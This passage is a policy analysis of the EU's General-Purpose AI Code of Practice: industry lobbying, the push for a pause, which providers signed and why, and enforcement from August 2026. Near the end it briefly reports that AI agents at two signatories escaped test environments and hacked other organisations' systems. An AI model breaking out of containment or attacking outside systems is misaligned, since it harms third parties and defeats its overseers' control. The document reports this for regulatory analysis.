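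Benifei also joined Axel Voss, Michael McNamara, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak in alleging that the Commission had allowed last-minute removals of public transparency elements and a weakening of risk assessment and mitigation. A comparison of the third draft with the final Code supports them on the loss of transparency. The third draft expected all signatories with systemic-risk models to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports. The final Code requires these summaries only where they are necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and exempts models that are similarly safe or safer. Because the two texts were four months apart, the comparison does not show whether the chairs made the change at the last minute.

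The five members also asked why the Commission had not consulted Parliament when most providers had "reportedly" seen the full final draft. The word "reportedly" suggests that they were relying on others' accounts. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, wrote that all participants got an overview of the final text at the closing plenary on 3 July. If providers also had the full text, they could check wording that other participants had only heard summarised.

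### The campaign for a pause

Governments as well as companies raised the idea of a pause. Poland did so at a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June, and the Czech Republic wanted a pause of at least two years, the IAPP reported. On 26 June, CCIA Europe urged the heads of state and government meeting in Brussels to "stop the clock" on the Act until all the missing guidance and standards were in place, but it did not propose a date. Its members included Alphabet, Meta and Apple, according to a Reuters report that the IAPP cited.

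A letter from 33 European start-up founders and investors followed on 30 June. On 3 July, 46 chief executives asked the Commission for a two-year pause. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) lists the heads of Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French model developer Mistral among them. The pause would cover the rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. The executives wanted time to comply and time for the EU to simplify the rules. Simplifying them went further than waiting for guidance because it meant changing the law.

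Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered on 4 July that there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause for the legal deadlines. *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) quoted him as saying the day before that the AI Board was discussing when companies should implement the Code, and that the end of 2025 was being considered. The Commission then gave signatories some leeway. The Italian news agency ANSA (2025) reported that the AI Office would treat signatories that did not fully implement the Code straight away as acting in good faith. Google and other companies had asked for a grace period, and this came close to one for signatories.

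### Was late guidance a reason to wait?

The Commission's guidance was late. When the Code came out, it still had not published its guidelines on who counts as a provider of a general-purpose model, or the template for the public summary of training content. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi said in Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* that how well the guidelines matched the Code would matter a great deal. Firms that fine-tune other companies' models had the best case for more time, because they could not yet be sure that the duties applied to them.

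Laura Caroli and Risto Uuk replied that the duties were in Articles 53 and 55, which companies had known since mid-2024, and that fines were still a year away. They attributed the Code's lateness partly to criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. They wrote that the chairs and the AI Office had spent the last two months trying to accommodate industry's concerns. Neither author is neutral, since Caroli had worked for Benifei for ten years and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute. But COMMUNIA, which has different interests, also blamed stakeholders who pushed back against the Code.

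Industry pressure probably delayed the Code, though nobody has shown by how much. It is a weaker explanation for the late guidelines, which the Commission wrote itself, and it doesn't justify denying more time to a small firm that had lobbied nobody. The bigger weakness in the campaign's case is the length of the proposed pause. The Code came out ten weeks after the Act's deadline, which might justify a delay of a few months but hardly one of two years.

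### What the campaign achieved

The Commission issued the guidelines later in July and the final template on 24 July, according to Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Providers had the final template for nine days before the duty to publish a summary began, although a draft had been available for months. The Commission and the AI Board approved the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, as planned.

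The campaign had more success with high-risk systems. In July 2025, Kroet's *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code* cited a source who said the Commission might postpone the duties for these systems, but no others, if technical standards were not ready. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. The amendment moved the duties, which were due to start in August 2026, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

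The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which had already applied for almost a year, or the start of their enforcement. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. For models on the market before August 2025, the Commission had set enforcement to start in August 2027.

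## How the associations' statements compare with companies' decisions to sign

Most of the large providers, including Google, a member of CCIA Europe, signed the Code within about three weeks of its publication. Meta, another member, refused. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only one of the three chapters. CCIA had been warning since December 2024 that developers might not sign.

### Warnings before the final text

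In its statement on the second draft, CCIA Europe said that developer adherence was "seriously at risk without major improvements in the next draft". In early January 2025 eight digital associations told the Commission that the Code would add requirements outside the Act's scope, according to Stieffatre in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*.

Companies then began to comment individually. On 4 February Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, told a Brussels audience that the Code was "unworkable and infeasible" and put "unnecessary hurdles" in the way of Western open-source models. Haeck (2025) reported in *EU rules for advanced AI are step in wrong direction, Google says* that Kaplan indicated Meta would not sign the Code in its current form. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the draft a "step in the wrong direction" and criticised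 its measures on copyright and third-party testing, but said it was "too soon to tell" whether Google would sign.

These warnings mattered because a voluntary code would have achieved little without the main providers. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" if the companies didn't sign, and that the drafters therefore wanted to concede "enough to get them to sign". At the AI summit in Paris, a week after the criticism from Meta and Google, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden".

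### What the companies wrote to governments

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that Google and Microsoft, in their confidential papers to member states, used identical words to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. The third draft of the code made that change.

Other company papers are public because Germany's lobby register publishes statements that lobbyists send to ministries and members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. The companies did not put their names in the text, but the register shows who filed each paper. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the economy ministry *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* on 10 February 2025 and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* on 8 April, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften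 für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). On 17 February, Google's German subsidiary sent the finance ministry *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* and sent members of the Bundestag a one-page German version, *AI Act Code of Practice*, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025).

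Google's summary closely resembles CCIA's December statement. CCIA complained that the second draft revived ideas lawmakers had rejected, and two months later Google told the finance ministry that the draft included ideas "debated and rejected during the legislative process". Both objected to mandatory third-party assessment, far-reaching copyright measures and the exposure of trade secrets, and neither cited a vote or an amendment. Google left out CCIA's other example of a rejected idea, different treatment for small and large developers, which is the one the Act contradicts. Google also wrongly told the ministry that "members of civil society" led the working groups. The German version correctly describes the leaders as academic experts.

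Microsoft's February paper is more technical. The company wanted two copyright measures deleted because, in its view, they reversed the burden of proof, and it objected to giving external evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models. It also accused the drafters of treating the Act's recitals as enforceable obligations. In April, however, Microsoft relied on Recital 114 to argue that providers may choose between internal and external testing. The two positions are compatible because a recital can help interpret an article without creating a duty, but the chairs could have defended some of their own use of recitals in the same way.

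Neither company mentioned discrimination in these short papers, so the identical wording must come from other documents. The register lists several possible sources, including 102 pages that Google sent to the economy ministry on 15 January 2025, the day comments on the second draft closed.

Identical wording on such a specific point is unlikely to be a coincidence. The campaigners concluded that Google and Microsoft had coordinated their positions down to minute details. The companies may have done so, but one could also have copied the other's draft, or both could have used text from an association. The last possibility is realistic because Microsoft states in its register entry, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Microsoft Deutschland GmbH* (2025), that it helps to write the position papers of associations it belongs to, which include Bitkom and eco. No public document shows that an association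 supplied the wording on discrimination, or that the two companies' request caused the change in the third draft.

The overlap between Google's summary and CCIA's statement is weaker evidence of coordination, because the wording differs and any provider's lawyer comparing the draft with the Act would have found much the same gaps.

### Who signed

The French developer Mistral was the first leading company to commit, though its chief executive had joined the call for a two-year pause on 3 July. OpenAI followed on 11 July, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* made the company's signature conditional on the AI Board's approval of the text.

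Meta said on 18 July that it would not sign the code, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). At about the same time, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft would probably sign but still had to read the documents. He also welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, according to an extract republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Anthropic said on 21 July that it intended to sign, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Google followed on 30 July and xAI on 31 July, according to Stieffatre's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*.

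| Company | Known association membership | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Unclear | Signed (committed by 11 July) | Not known |
| OpenAI | Unclear | Signed (announced 11 July) | The Code is a framework for complying with the Act |
| Meta | CCIA | Refused (18 July) | Legal uncertainty; measures beyond the Act's scope |
| Anthropic | Unclear | Signed (announced 21 July) | The Code advances transparency, safety and accountability |
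| Google | CCIA | Signed (announced 30 July) | Hopes the Code will promote access to AI tools; concerns remain |
| xAI | Unclear | Signed the safety chapter only (announced 31 July) | The other chapters harm innovation; copyright rules are "over-reach" |
| Microsoft | Bitkom, eco, Business Software Alliance | Signed (called it "likely" in July) | Wanted "to find a way to be supportive" |
| Amazon | CCIA (in 2019) | Signed | Not known |

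The evidence for Amazon's membership is six years older than the evidence for Meta's and Google's. Microsoft's register entry of April 2025 lists its ties to Bitkom and eco, and Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (July 2025) described the Business Software Alliance as representing Microsoft.

The European Commission's list has 21 full signatories, including IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and the six in the table. xAI is listed as having signed only the safety and security chapter, as it was in a copy of the page from 4 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025). Two CCIA members are not on the list: Meta, and Apple, which the AI Office had reportedly invited to the provider workshops. If Amazon was still a member, the four large companies linked to CCIA split evenly, since Google and Amazon signed and Meta and Apple did not.

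### The same complaints, different decisions

According to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, Kaplan said Meta refused to sign because the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". CCIA had made both points eight days earlier and tied them to particular measures, such as complaint handling and external evaluations. Kaplan does not name any measures in the published extracts of his post.

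Kaplan relied instead on a letter from European companies asking the Commission to "Stop the Clock". He counted 44 signatories, including Airbus and Siemens, according to TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says*. The letter was weak support for refusing to sign the Code, because the companies wanted more time before the rules applied and one of them, Mistral, had since agreed to sign.

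Google signed the Code despite repeating much of the criticism. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. All three concerns were already in its February summary. But Google also wrote that the final Code "comes closer" to supporting Europe's economic goals than the early text had, a more favorable assessment than its own association had given.

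Something other than the complaints about the code must have determined which companies signed. The reason may have been commercial. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI services to European businesses, which are likely to ask for evidence of compliance, whereas Meta was best known for models that anyone could download. This is a guess, and none of these companies gave it as a reason.

### Forecast, bargaining position or compromise?

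CCIA's December warning did poorly as a forecast. Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature fit it, but Google and Amazon signed even though CCIA still considered the text disproportionate in July, so by its own account the Code had not improved enough. CCIA could reply that it had only spoken of a risk and that the drafts did change after December. CCIA made no prediction in its July statement about who would sign, so the signatures do not refute that statement.

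There is better evidence that the criticism was a bargaining position. CCIA and Google issued their warnings while the chairs could still change the text, and the companies' papers contain specific requests. Google wanted providers' duties on opt-outs and on checking datasets limited to "reasonable efforts". Microsoft's April paper proposes amendments to the third draft. It asked the chairs only to encourage external assessment, and only where a model posed additional risks, the provider lacked expertise, and qualified assessors were available. These were roughly the second draft's conditions in a much weaker form. Microsoft also wanted harmful manipulation removed from the list of compulsory risks. The final Code kept manipulation on that list and external assessment as the default, yet Microsoft signed, so its objections were evidently not conditions for signing.

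Meta does not fit this reading so well, because it carried out its threat. CCIA also kept criticising the Code after the chairs had finished and there was no draft left to amend, but there was still something to bargain over. The AI Board had not yet approved the Code, the Commission had not published its guidelines, and the AI Office had to decide how strictly to apply the text. Google said it would work with the AI Office to ensure that the Code was "proportionate".

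The third possibility is that CCIA's statements were a compromise among members who disagreed. In its July statement, CCIA did not say whether companies should sign, so Google and Meta could both accept it. CCIA did not mention open-source models in that statement or the one in December. Kaplan had emphasized them in February, but they mattered less to most of the other large members. Associations with different members were also more positive. The Business Software Alliance welcomed the improvements. Bitkom (2025) thought the text could provide legal certainty and found it simpler and closer to the Act than the first drafts, but still wanted vague testing duties revised and bureaucracy reduced.

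However, a compromise would normally be milder than what individual members say, and CCIA was harsher than Google. An association may be useful because it can be blunt when its members must keep dealing with the regulator. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was the case without records of CCIA's internal discussions. Bargaining best explains the statements on the drafts. Disagreement among members would explain why CCIA attacked the final Code so strongly without advising anyone to reject it.

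### Is signing a disadvantage?

On 10 July CCIA Europe claimed that signatories "remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories". It did not explain why, but a reasonable argument is that signatories commit to measures the Act does not expressly require, such as external assessment by default and a procedure for rightsholders' complaints. A company that does not sign has only the Act's own duties and can propose a cheaper way to meet them.

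A company that does not sign all of the Code must still persuade the AI Office that its own way of complying is good enough. Meta must do this for all its duties under the Act. xAI must do it for its duties on transparency and copyright, using what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means". In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested a gap analysis, in which a provider compares its own measures with those in the Code. A non-signatory may therefore have to work through the Code anyway and justify each departure from it. The law firm Paul, Weiss advised in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that developers might want to use the Code as a reference, since investigators could end up treating it as a baseline.

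Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, while Kroet reported that other providers would face more inspections. The AI Office had promised signatories leniency if they did not implement everything at once.

CCIA's claim is therefore probably wrong for most providers. It may hold for a company that objects to a few expensive commitments and has the lawyers to defend an alternative, though xAI's choice shows that such a company does not have to reject the whole Code. The signatures are decent evidence against the claim, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon can afford good legal advice and are unlikely to have accepted a clear disadvantage voluntarily. This evidence is not conclusive, since companies may also sign to stay on good terms with a regulator. Bertuzzi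 reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

### Enforcement since August 2026

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, describes how the company had strengthened its safety, security and transparency practices in line with the EU framework. Meta does not seem to have changed its position on the Code, and enforcement for its older models starts only in August 2027.

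In the United States, Meta and five other companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported. The agreement implements a White House pledge that has no legal force, as Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) pointed out. Auditing a company's controls is different from testing its models for systemic risks, but the agreement suggests that Meta does not object to voluntary commitments or outside scrutiny as such.

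Anthropic and OpenAI, both signatories, may be the first providers to face formal investigations. The Commission plans to open them as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December that Reuters summarised. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, The Next Web wrote that month.

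These plans show that signing the code gives a company no immunity. They don't show that signing made Anthropic and OpenAI worse off, because the reported trigger was the hacking, not their signatures. The Commission may also have to decide whether the Act covers the tests at all, since some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption applies to them.
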